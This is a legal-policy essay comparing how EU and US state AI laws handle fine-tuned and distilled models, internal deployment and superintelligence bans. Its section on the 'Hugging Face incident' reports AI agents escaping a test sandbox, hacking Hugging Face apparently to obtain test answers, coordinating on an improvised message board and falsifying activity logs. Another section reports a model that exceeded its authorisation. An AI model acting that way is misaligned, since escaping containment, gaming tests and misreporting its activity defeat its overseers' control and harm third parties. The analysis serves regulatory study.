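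A court might have avoided this result by treating the fine-tuned model as a copy "combined with other software", which describes the model in nearly any working product. Leaving out the $10 million would have been better.

The bill was also unclear about C's maximum penalty, which was 10% of the cost of the computing power "used to train the covered model". The maximum would have been $1.2 million if only C's fine-tuning counted, or $16.2 million if A's original $150 million counted too. C's lawyers would have had a good argument for the lower figure, since C never paid for A's computing power.

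### A frontier model with no frontier developer

SB 53 has no separate test for fine-tuning by another company. Its definitions count later fine-tuning towards a model's training compute so, oddly, C's version is a frontier model with 3.4×10^26 operations (3×10^26 from A and 4×10^25 from C).

But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations of computing power. C itself used less than half of that. The statute refers to the compute that "the person has used", and C didn't use A's, although someone could argue that C takes over A's total along with A's weights.

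So C can release its version without a transparency report. If C received a copy of M's weights, made the changes and released the result itself, A doesn't have to publish a report either, because A isn't releasing it. If the modified model deceives people or helps someone attack a power grid, C has no duty to report the incident. A might have to if the incident counts as "pertaining to" one of A's frontier models, but the statute doesn't settle whether C's version is one of them.

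The answer changes if A fine-tunes the model for C on A's own servers because, as in the EU, much depends on who holds the weights. A would then be a frontier developer making a modified model available to someone else, and it would have to provide a report if the modification was substantial.

The amended RAISE Act uses the same definitions, so C would have no duties in New York either. C would also have had no duties under the RAISE bill of June 2025, because the $12 million it spent was far below the bill's $100 million threshold.

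### Models trained on another model's answers

Distillation is harder for these laws to handle than fine-tuning because a distilled model can have many of the original model's abilities without containing any of its weights. Comparing the two models' files would not show that one came from the other.

New York's original bill, the State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. According to Hunton, a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model under the bill if its compute cost more than $5 million.

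Whether S met that test depends on how much of its $6 million counts as compute cost. A paid $150 million for M's 3×10^26 operations, or 50 cents per 10^18. At the same price, S's own training cost only $500,000. Suppose the other $5.5 million paid for running M to write S's training text. If that counted too, S was a frontier model; otherwise it was far below the limit. The phrase "compute cost" doesn't clearly settle this, though the purpose of the clause favours including the $5.5 million.

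The definition had other gaps. It covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so A might have avoided it through reinforcement learning, by having M grade S's answers and training S to earn better grades. It also covered only smaller models, so a company could have avoided it by training a model as large as M on M's answers.

The clause would mostly have affected companies that the bill already covered. A had spent over $100 million on M, so it would have had duties for S as well. An unrelated startup that spent $6 million distilling M could have produced a frontier model, but it would not have been a large developer. The clause would therefore have stopped a large company from putting its most useful abilities into a small, unregulated model, but it would not have stopped outsiders from copying those abilities cheaply.

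Cooley reports that New York's amendment removed the distillation test anyway, and the definitions in S. 8828 contain no replacement. S used 10^24 operations, too few to make it a frontier model in New York or California.

SB 1047 had no distillation rule either. Only a copy of a covered model could be a derivative under the bill, and S is not a copy. Its whistleblower protection would still have covered an employee who told the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, including one outside the compute thresholds. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models.

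Members of Congress have been more interested in distillation as theft. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) describes the BLADE Act, which Senator Bill Hagerty introduced in August 2026 to target intellectual property infringement by Chinese developers who train their models on American ones. Such a law would protect A from copying, but it wouldn't require anyone to check whether the copy is dangerous, and it isn't aimed at A distilling its own model.

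### How the EU counts S's compute

S is over the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, so A probably has the basic model duties for it. Whether A also has the heavier safety duties depends on what compute a provider must count under the annex to the European Commission's guidelines.

A provider generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex makes an exception for distillation, where the compute used to train the parent model doesn't count. S's total therefore excludes the 3×10^26 FLOP used to train M.

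Running M to produce the training text does count if A keeps the text private, even for answers that A discards. At 50 cents per 10^18 operations, A's $5.5 million paid for 1.1×10^25 FLOP. The calculation is then

10^24 + 1.1×10^25 = 1.2×10^25 FLOP

which is above 10^25, so S is presumed to have systemic risk. Almost all of the total comes from M's work.

This result could easily change. Within the permitted 30% error, A could honestly estimate 9.5×10^24 FLOP and conclude that S was below the threshold. And the compute used to generate *publicly accessible* synthetic data doesn't count, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. If A published M's answers before training S on them, S's total would fall to 10^24 FLOP, though S would be exactly as capable. Everyone else could then train on the answers too.

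S may also be a version of M under the lifecycle rule rather than a separate model, because the guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends. A would then have the full safety duties regardless of S's own total. But the annex allows for a distilled model to be distinct from its parent, and S has its own weights and perhaps its own large pre-training run. It is unclear from the text which reading is right. A regulator worried about S would do better to designate it individually than to argue that it is a version of M.

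An outside company that distilled M would also have to count the compute that A's servers used to answer its questions, and it would usually not know how much that was.

| Rule | C's fine-tuned version of M | A's distilled model S |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | C has no model duties if it knows or can estimate M's compute, and full duties if it can't; A may be responsible if it holds the weights | General-purpose model; systemic risk presumed if M's answers stay private |
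| SB 1047 | New covered model, with C as its developer | Not covered |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Frontier model, but C is not a frontier developer | Not a frontier model |
| RAISE bill of June 2025 | C not covered, because it spent too little | Frontier model if the cost of running M counts, with A responsible |

The rules that would most clearly have covered C's model and S are in a bill the governor vetoed and a bill New York rewrote.

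### Would company-wide duties avoid the problem?

Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that, with their regular company-wide reports, nobody would have to decide whether S is a new model or how to count M's answers.

This is a strong reply for a developer's own models. The EU's lifecycle rule already achieves part of this, but it requires a judgement about where M ends and S begins, which a company-wide duty avoids. A company-wide duty could also cover some modifications by customers. If C fine-tunes M on A's servers, A stores and runs the result, so A would have to include it in its report. The law could require A to check what its customers are doing before letting them retrain a powerful model.

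The reply is much weaker once C has its own copy of the weights. C's $12 million is 1.2% of the $1 billion research budget at which Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover a company. Eighty companies could each make a fine-tune like C's, for a total of $960 million, and the law would cover none of them. A can't supervise them if it has already published the weights, and A's own budget is also too small for the law to cover it.

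Their hybrid, which applies company-wide duties to any developer that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, would cover A and therefore S. For C, someone would still have to decide whether a company that added 4×10^25 FLOP to M has "trained" a model of that size. SB 53's drafters faced the same question, and their wording probably leaves C out.

A law about large developers therefore still needs a rule for smaller companies that modify their models. A fairly light rule could require C to identify the model it started from, describe what it changed, and test whether M's safeguards still work, with heavier duties only if the tests revealed a dangerous new ability. This rule would address the European Commission's underlying question about significant changes more directly than the one-third figure does, and C could follow it without knowing how much compute A had used.

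## Whether duties begin at training, internal use or release

A law that settles which version of a model it covers must also say when its duties start. A developer may spend months training a model and more months using it internally before releasing it, and some models may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release.

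The table sorts the main duties by the event that starts them.

| Event | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning or starting a large training run | Notice to the Commission | Security, shutdown ability, safety protocol | Company becomes a frontier developer; large ones need a safety framework |
| Internal use | Disputed | Risk assessment and safeguards, unless the use is only for training, evaluation or legal compliance | Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments |
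| Release | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary and, at the latest, the safety duties | The same assessment and safeguards, if not already done | Transparency report |
| Serious incident | Report to the AI Office | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |

### A model that nobody outside the company can use

Most of the EU's model duties, and its definition of a provider, depend on placing a model on the market. This means first supplying the model, even free of charge, for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. A company that never offers its model to anyone could therefore argue that it isn't a provider and has no provider's duties. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

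But one duty clearly starts earlier. Before training is complete, a provider may have to notify the European Commission that its model will pass 10^25 FLOP. Read literally, "provider" excludes a company that has not yet placed its model on the market, so nobody would have to send the notice. The rule makes sense only if the term includes a company that intends to do so. That covers most developers, but perhaps not one with no such plans.

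The Act's references to a model's lifecycle also suggest that duties begin before release. Its recitals call for risk assessment and security throughout the lifecycle, which the Commission takes to begin with the large pre-training run. The Commission's guidelines add that a provider must comply from the moment its model meets the conditions for systemic risk. These passages could mean that a developer must protect the weights from theft during training, or only that a provider must account for the earlier stages once its model is on the market. Under the second reading, a developer whose weights were stolen before release might not have broken the Act.

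If a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, Recital 97 treats the model as placed on the market. Under Article 3, putting a system into service can include supplying it for the company's own use. But the recital exempts models used for purely internal processes if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.

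Whether company A qualifies for the exemption depends on how it uses its model M. If A's staff use M only to summarise their meetings, A probably qualifies. If A uses M to screen job applicants, that affects their rights, which counts against an exemption. If M checks customers' messages for abuse on a service that A already sells, the work is arguably essential to that service. Research is harder to classify. If M writes much of the code for A's next model, A could say that no third party is receiving anything yet, but a regulator could answer that A would have no product to sell without M's work.

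Pistillo calls the EU AI Act's coverage of internal deployment an open question and gives arguments on both sides. Article 2 covers systems that a company puts into service, organisations in the EU that use a system, and some systems outside the EU whose output people use in the EU. But Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service.

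The argument that the Act covers internal use is weaker for models than for systems, because Article 2(1), which sets out whom the Act covers, refers to putting into service only for systems. Legislators could have used the same words for models if they had wanted to cover their internal use. Recital 97 partly fills this gap, but a recital explains the articles and can't create a duty that the articles don't contain.

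The code of practice partly supports the other side. Its safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and Pistillo finds that the chapter indirectly refers to internal deployment for this purpose. A developer would probably use such an ability itself before selling it, so a risk assessment that ignored internal use would leave out much of the danger. However, the code is voluntary and doesn't determine what the Act requires.

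The exemptions look strongest for a model that a few researchers run in experiments, and much weaker for one that does a large share of a company's daily work, even if the company never sells access to it.

### SB 1047 started before training

SB 1047 was clearer about when duties began. It would have required a developer to have security measures, a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol in place before starting to train a covered model.

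The developer had further duties before it used the model for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, or made it available to the public. It first had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not use the model for such purposes if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer that used a model to write its own software would have had these duties even if it never sold the model.

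The exception for evaluation was hard to avoid, because a developer can't assess a model without running it. But an evaluation can itself be dangerous, and the developer would then have had to rely on the precautions it took before training.

New York's RAISE bill of June 2025 also counted a developer's own use as deployment, with similar exceptions. The amended law follows SB 53 in defining deployment as making a model available to a third party.

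### What California hears about internal use

SB 53 covers a company from the start of a frontier training run but requires a transparency report only at release. In between, California relies mainly on large frontier developers' own frameworks and on summaries they send to the state.

According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53*, the framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and precautions when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The statute doesn't define "extensively", so a developer has some freedom to decide when a staff trial becomes extensive use.

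A large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the rule quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. Developers submit the summaries confidentially through a portal, so the public doesn't learn from them which unreleased models a company is using.

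The word "any" weakens this duty, because a developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes, and the state sets no minimum standard for them. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that such a rule encourages companies to skip assessments or do them less rigorously. The framework limits this somewhat, since the developer must follow its own published approach to internal risks. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of some risk assessments for internally used models among the changes to the bill.

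The amended RAISE Act has an equivalent duty. The summaries go to New York's new office, which may be able to use its rulemaking power to ask for more detail. A large frontier developer must also have a disclosure statement on file before it develops a frontier model in the state, but the statement does not describe what the model can do.

Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws restrict what agencies can do with information about internal use. If a summary revealed an alarming advance in automated AI research, the federal government would probably have to respond, and the summary would be of little use if the state agency couldn't share it.

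### Company A's six months

Suppose Company A starts training a model, M, on 1 January 2027 and trains it at a steady rate for 60 days, using 3×10^26 FLOP in total. A's staff use M from March, and A starts selling access to it in September, including in the EU.

M passes the EU's 10^25 threshold after two days of training and California and New York's 10^26 threshold after 20 days. These dates hardly matter, because A planned the whole run in advance. A is therefore a frontier developer in both states from the first day, and its notice to the European Commission may be due before training starts.

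Whether A's other EU duties apply from March to August depends on what its staff do with M. If they use it only for research, A has a good argument that these duties begin in September. If they also use it to screen job applicants or help run a service A already sells, recital 97 suggests that the duties begin earlier. A cautious company would prepare its documentation and risk assessments in March, since it will need them by September anyway.

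A's revenue of $200 million is too low for California or New York to require summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. If its revenue had been $600 million in the previous year, it would have to send each state about two summaries over the six months on the default schedule, provided it had made any assessments. At $200 million, A could use M to write its software, manage its servers and help design its next model for those six months without having to send either state a report, unless something went badly wrong.

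SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol by January and a risk assessment by March. It would also have applied to A at its actual size.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It had switched off some of their usual safety filters for the test. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable unreleased model escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that around 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that 700 joined the attack.

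KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI learned that its own models had caused it during testing.

OpenAI already had duties under SB 53 as a large frontier developer. Its framework had to cover internal use and its response to critical safety incidents. The dispute is about whether it also had to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

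Only SB 53's deception category seems likely to apply, because the others require actual harm. That category covers deception only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53's exclusion for evaluations covers only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. As Arnold and Llerena point out, OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

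Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena were less sure that any deception had taken place, since the agents might just have used every available means to solve their task. METR's findings, published in late August after Snow had testified, included evidence that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. That makes deception much easier to argue, but the condition about catastrophic risk is still the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena note that nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, far short of the mass injury or billion-dollar damage in the statute.

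Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though the later evidence makes it more doubtful. It also shows a problem with the rule, because a company has to judge whether an incident reveals catastrophic risk before the state has the information that would help answer that question. The committee's analysis shows that lawmakers had narrowed some incident categories to cases of actual harm before the bill passed.

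New York's law would not have required a report either, because it was not yet in force and uses the same definition. SB 1047, Senator Wiener's vetoed bill, might have required one, and Wiener told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the incident. The bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, or a critical failure of controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This definition seems to fit the incident better, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

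In the EU, OpenAI's duties may differ between the two models. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, then under the Commission's lifecycle rule OpenAI's duties for it continued during internal tests. For the unreleased model, OpenAI has a stronger claim to the exemption for testing before release. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about containment breaches, but it doesn't appear to have said publicly which duties applied to which model.

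The most forceful public response used older laws. On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 per violation, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Press accounts of the suit mention no separate claim under SB 53.

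The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were reported losses of control, not confirmed attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

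A nuisance claim doesn't depend on a release date, so it can apply directly to dangerous testing. But the state filed this claim four months after the attack. A court would have to decide afterwards what precautions OpenAI should have taken, whereas a frontier AI law can set them in advance.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorisation. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training.

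OpenAI doesn't have to publish a transparency report in California for a model it hasn't made available to others. Most EU duties would not have begun either, unless using the model internally counts as placing it on the market. If OpenAI had planned to sell the model in the EU and expected its training to pass 10^25 FLOP, it should have notified the Commission while that plan was still in place. The effect of that notice is less clear if OpenAI later drops the release.

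California's rules on internal use could still apply to the shelved model. If OpenAI assesses the catastrophic risk of using the model internally, it must include that assessment in its summaries to Cal OES. No regulator appears to have said publicly whether it has received such an assessment, or which duties apply to the model.

If OpenAI later trains the base model further and releases the result under another name, the EU's lifecycle rule would treat the shelved version and the released version as stages of the same model, so the risk assessment would have to take account of what went wrong with the shelved one. SB 53 would require a transparency report on the new release but would not expressly require OpenAI to describe the shelved version.

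Shelving the model was probably the cautious decision, and a law shouldn't discourage it. But if duties begin only at release, a company has the fewest duties for the models it considers too risky to sell, even while it keeps their weights and continues to train them.

### The case for waiting until release

Developers train many models that fail or turn out to be useless. If each one needed a safety report before training, researchers would spend time describing risks that never existed. They might also avoid unusual experiments, including some that could make models safer. The EU's exemptions for research protect against this. High compute thresholds also help, since few experiments use 10^26 operations, but the law would cover many more if legislators later lowered the thresholds.

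Release also has a fairly clear date, because customers can see when a model becomes available. Outsiders can therefore check whether the report arrived on time. Internal use often begins gradually. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of how its staff used several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". It would be hard to name the day a duty based on internal use should have begun.

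A model that stays inside a company can't give harmful advice to the public or help a stranger build a weapon. Its users are employees, whom the company can train and supervise. For risks that depend on large numbers of users, lawmakers have little reason to impose the full duties before anyone outside the company has access.

### The case for starting earlier

The Hugging Face incident weakens the argument about public exposure, because Hugging Face was not a customer and the test was supposed to be isolated. A thief can also steal a model's weights before release. Security duties that start at release would come too late to prevent either kind of harm.

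Unreleased models may also be the most dangerous. Arnold and Llerena expect the models that developers use internally to be more capable than those they sell, and sometimes to have fewer safeguards, especially during tests. The gap in capability could grow if companies use their best models to speed up their research. A government that learns about models only at release would then know less and less about what the leading companies can do. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

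Duties could start earlier without every document being due earlier. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports on unreleased models, which would also reduce the pressure to rush an assessment just before a launch and avoid the need to find the exact day internal use began. After a serious incident, a company could send a short notice at once and a fuller report when it had dealt with the problem.

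OpenAI has asked California to impose duties that begin during training, although it originally opposed SB 53, the law it now wants to strengthen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose that company's confidential information, and would strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors, but its proposal makes it harder to argue that such duties are unworkable.

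The best starting date probably differs from duty to duty. Protection against theft should begin before the model's weights are worth stealing, and containment should be in place before a developer tests the model for dangerous abilities. A risk assessment should come before the model can change important company systems or work for long periods without supervision. Instructions for customers aren't needed until the developer has customers. SB 1047 came closest to this arrangement. The existing summaries in California and New York could provide more protection if the states set minimum standards for the underlying assessments and required the summaries from any company that trains a frontier model, including one as small as Company A.

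## Where a prohibition on superintelligence could attach

SB 1047 would have let developers train large models if they first took precautions. A prohibition on superintelligence would rule out some training altogether. Its drafters would have to decide whether to forbid a kind of model, system, company or work, and they could learn from a few bans already in AI laws.

### Bans in existing laws

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use an AI system for certain practices. The first practice listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* is the use of manipulative techniques that cause people significant harm. Other banned practices include inferring emotions at work and scraping facial images from the internet, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Digital Omnibus added bans concerning AI-generated intimate images and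 child sexual abuse material, which apply from 2 December 2026.

*Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act's prohibited practices, lists ten prohibitions. No assessment or documentation makes a listed practice lawful, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, compared with 3% for breaches of the model duties. The prohibitions also apply to systems released under an open-source licence, according to Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

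Article 5 covers use as well as sale, so it applies to an employer that builds an emotion-reading tool only for its own offices. But it does not mention development, and the Act exempts much research and testing before release. A ban on superintelligence with the same wording would probably let a company train a superintelligent model and experiment with it.

The European Commission reviews the list of banned practices every year and reports to EU lawmakers, according to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). This gives lawmakers a regular opportunity to add superintelligence to the list, but they would also need to add the word "develop".

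These bans took effect in February 2025, and a year later no authority had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises in *Prohibited practices* that each case needs its own assessment. This can work for an emotion-reading tool, because an authority can examine the tool and stop its use before it does much more harm.

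The American bans concerned dangerous models, whatever their purpose. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it internally for most purposes, if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE bill of June 2025 had a similar prohibition for large developers. Neither would have stopped anyone from training such a model. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and New York's 2026 amendment removed the prohibition from RAISE.

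SB 53 does not prohibit any model. If a large frontier developer found that its new model could help someone make a nerve agent, it could still release the model, provided it reported its assessment honestly and its own framework allowed the release. A promise in the framework never to release such a model would bind the developer only until it changed the framework.

The amended RAISE Act bars large frontier developers from operating without a disclosure statement, but that bar ends once the developer files and pays, no matter how dangerous its model is.

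### Why a ban can't wait for test results

A developer can write a transparency report about a finished model, but a ban on superintelligence has to apply before the system is finished. The ban's supporters fear that people could lose control of the system as soon as it exists. Even testing a finished system to find out whether the law forbids it could be dangerous. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing their abilities.

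A ban therefore has to rely on signs that are visible before superintelligence exists, such as the size of a planned training run, the performance of weaker models, or the purpose of a research project. These signs are imperfect, so the law will forbid some work that would never have produced superintelligence and may allow some work that does.

The argument that a threshold can serve as a rough first filter is much weaker for a ban than for a disclosure law, because mistakes under a ban do more harm. A disclosure law that covers a harmless model may make its developer write an unnecessary report, whereas a ban would stop the developer from building the model at all, and the public might lose a useful medical tool. A disclosure law that misses a dangerous model leaves the government badly informed, but a ban that misses superintelligence fails to prevent the only thing it was meant to prevent,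 perhaps irreversibly.

A ban that carries prison sentences would also give a company a strong reason to keep quiet if it suspects its model is prohibited. Legislators could reduce this problem by treating companies leniently if they stop at once and report what they found.

### What the proposals would forbid

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public appeal that has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

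The statement calls for a ban on an activity, development, but doesn't specify when development begins or who would enforce the ban. Leaving out these details is reasonable in a statement meant to show how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence, but a legislature would have to settle both.

Draft treaties are more specific about the activity they would prohibit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on a limit on computing power and partly modelled on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

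A later draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would restrict the scale of AI training and prohibit research that "advances toward artificial superintelligence or endangers the agreement's verifiability". Research that endangers verifiability might include ways to spread a training run across many small sites so that inspectors don't notice it. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

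Two American bills address superintelligence by name, but only one would ban it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September, would create a federal testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. Those who refused, or who deployed a system without complying, would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

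The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines superintelligence only in its instructions to the programme, which would assess whether AI might reach that level and suggest responses, including possible nationalisation. The bill bans developers from deploying a system if they do not take part in the programme, but it does not require the system to pass any test. A developer that cooperated fully could therefore deploy a system that the tests had shown to be superintelligent, unless Congress passed another law first. The bill also defines "deploy" as providing access "outside the custody of the developer", so a company that refused to take part could use its system internally without breaking the ban, though it would still face fines for refusing.

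Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill under which "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligence, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary they released in early September 2026. The bill would also ban acquiring and distributing it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* puts the threshold at 10^25 operations. If that is right, the pause would cover training runs as large as those for Company A's model M (3×10^26) and Company D's largest model (5×10^25), although neither model is superintelligent. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced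 models and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in Congress, though some employees of leading AI companies support it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Britain also has a bill for a ban, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

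| Proposal | What it would forbid | What brings someone under it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not specified |
| 2023 draft treaty | Dangerous AI development | A global cap on computing power |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Large-scale training and research towards superintelligence | The scale of training or the subject of the research |
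| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deploying an advanced system without joining the testing programme | More than 10^26 operations |
| Sanders–Casar bill, permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | What the AI can do |
| Sanders–Casar bill, temporary pause | Developing advanced AI | Reportedly more than 10^25 operations |

### How good is superintelligent?

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition within three weeks. Their first summary described an AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Critics could have argued that existing chatbots already met it. The release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to an AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains".

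The second definition is narrower, but it still leaves open which humans the AI has to beat. Suppose examiners tested a model on 100 kinds of intellectual work, and it beat the average adult in 85, the average professional in 55 and the best living specialist in 10. The first definition would probably cover this model. Under the second, the model would be illegal if "human" meant an average adult or professional, but legal if it meant the best specialist. It would fall far short of the superintelligence in the Future of Life Institute's statement, which would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

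The Hawley–Blumenthal definition covers an AI only if it matches humans across most domains, can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended settings, and can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The last condition would be hard to apply because examiners would have to judge both whether a system might be able to modify itself and whether the result might escape control.

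Sanders and Casar also count as superintelligent any AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity". Meeting this test alone is enough, so it could cover a narrow system that was excellent at designing viruses but bad at everything else. That fits the purpose of preventing catastrophe, though few people would call such a system superintelligent.

### Three cases for testing a ban

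Three hypothetical developers show how much a ban's effect depends on where it attaches. Suppose each is close to building something lawmakers would agree is superintelligent.

Company A, which has $200 million in revenue and spends $400 million a year on AI research, trains a new model, N, with 4×10^26 FLOP. Only its own staff use N.

Company E trains twelve specialised models with 9×10^24 FLOP each. It links them with scaffolding that divides up tasks, gives them a shared memory and runs thousands of copies at once. The combined system is superintelligent, although none of the models is on its own. Training all twelve took 1.08×10^26 FLOP and cost $54 million, at the same rate A paid for M (50 cents per 10^18 FLOP).

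Laboratory F, which resembles Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and spends $600 million a year but has no revenue. It plans a training run above 10^26 FLOP and intends to release nothing until it has built superintelligence.

### Forbidding a model

A ban on models is easiest to enforce as a cap on training compute, because an inspector with the plans for a run can check them against the cap without anyone having to test a dangerous model. The remedy is also fairly clear, since the government can stop the run and, if no copies have left the company, have the weights deleted.

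A cap of 10^26 FLOP on training compute would stop A from training N, even if A never meant to release it, and would stop F's planned run. It would not cover E, whose models were each trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.

Legislators could add up the compute of all the models in a system, which would put E slightly over the cap. The loose definitions that Sun and colleagues criticise might have this effect by accident. California defines a "model" as a kind of system, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an "AI system" as a "particular model, program, or tool". A prosecutor could argue that E's whole product is one program trained with 1.08×10^26 operations. But if E had used thousands of copies of one model, the total would still be only 9×10^24 FLOP, because E would have trained the model only once.

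A fixed cap also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, a run at a cap of X will achieve after t years what would take

X × 2^t

with today's methods. After three years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be worth 8×10^26 in today's terms. This may be the best argument for combining a cap with limits on research, as Scher and colleagues do. Without limits on research, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and would probably be slow to do it.

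Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take, so any cap on training compute involves a guess. A cap set too low would forbid many ordinary models, and one set too high might not prevent superintelligence. A cap on all training would also block large models that only predict the weather, though legislators could avoid this by covering only foundation models, as SB 53 does with its compute threshold.

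### Forbidding a system

People worry about superintelligence because of what it could do, and that depends on the whole system. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently in two harnesses. A ban that covered only models could miss a superintelligence made from legal parts, like E's. A ban on any system with the forbidden abilities would cover it, and nobody would need to count compute.

Whether such a ban covers N depends on which act it prohibits. A ban on selling the system would not affect A, but a ban on using it would, at least outside any exemption for research. Even a ban on use would apply late, because the abilities have to exist before anyone can find them. The same is true of F.

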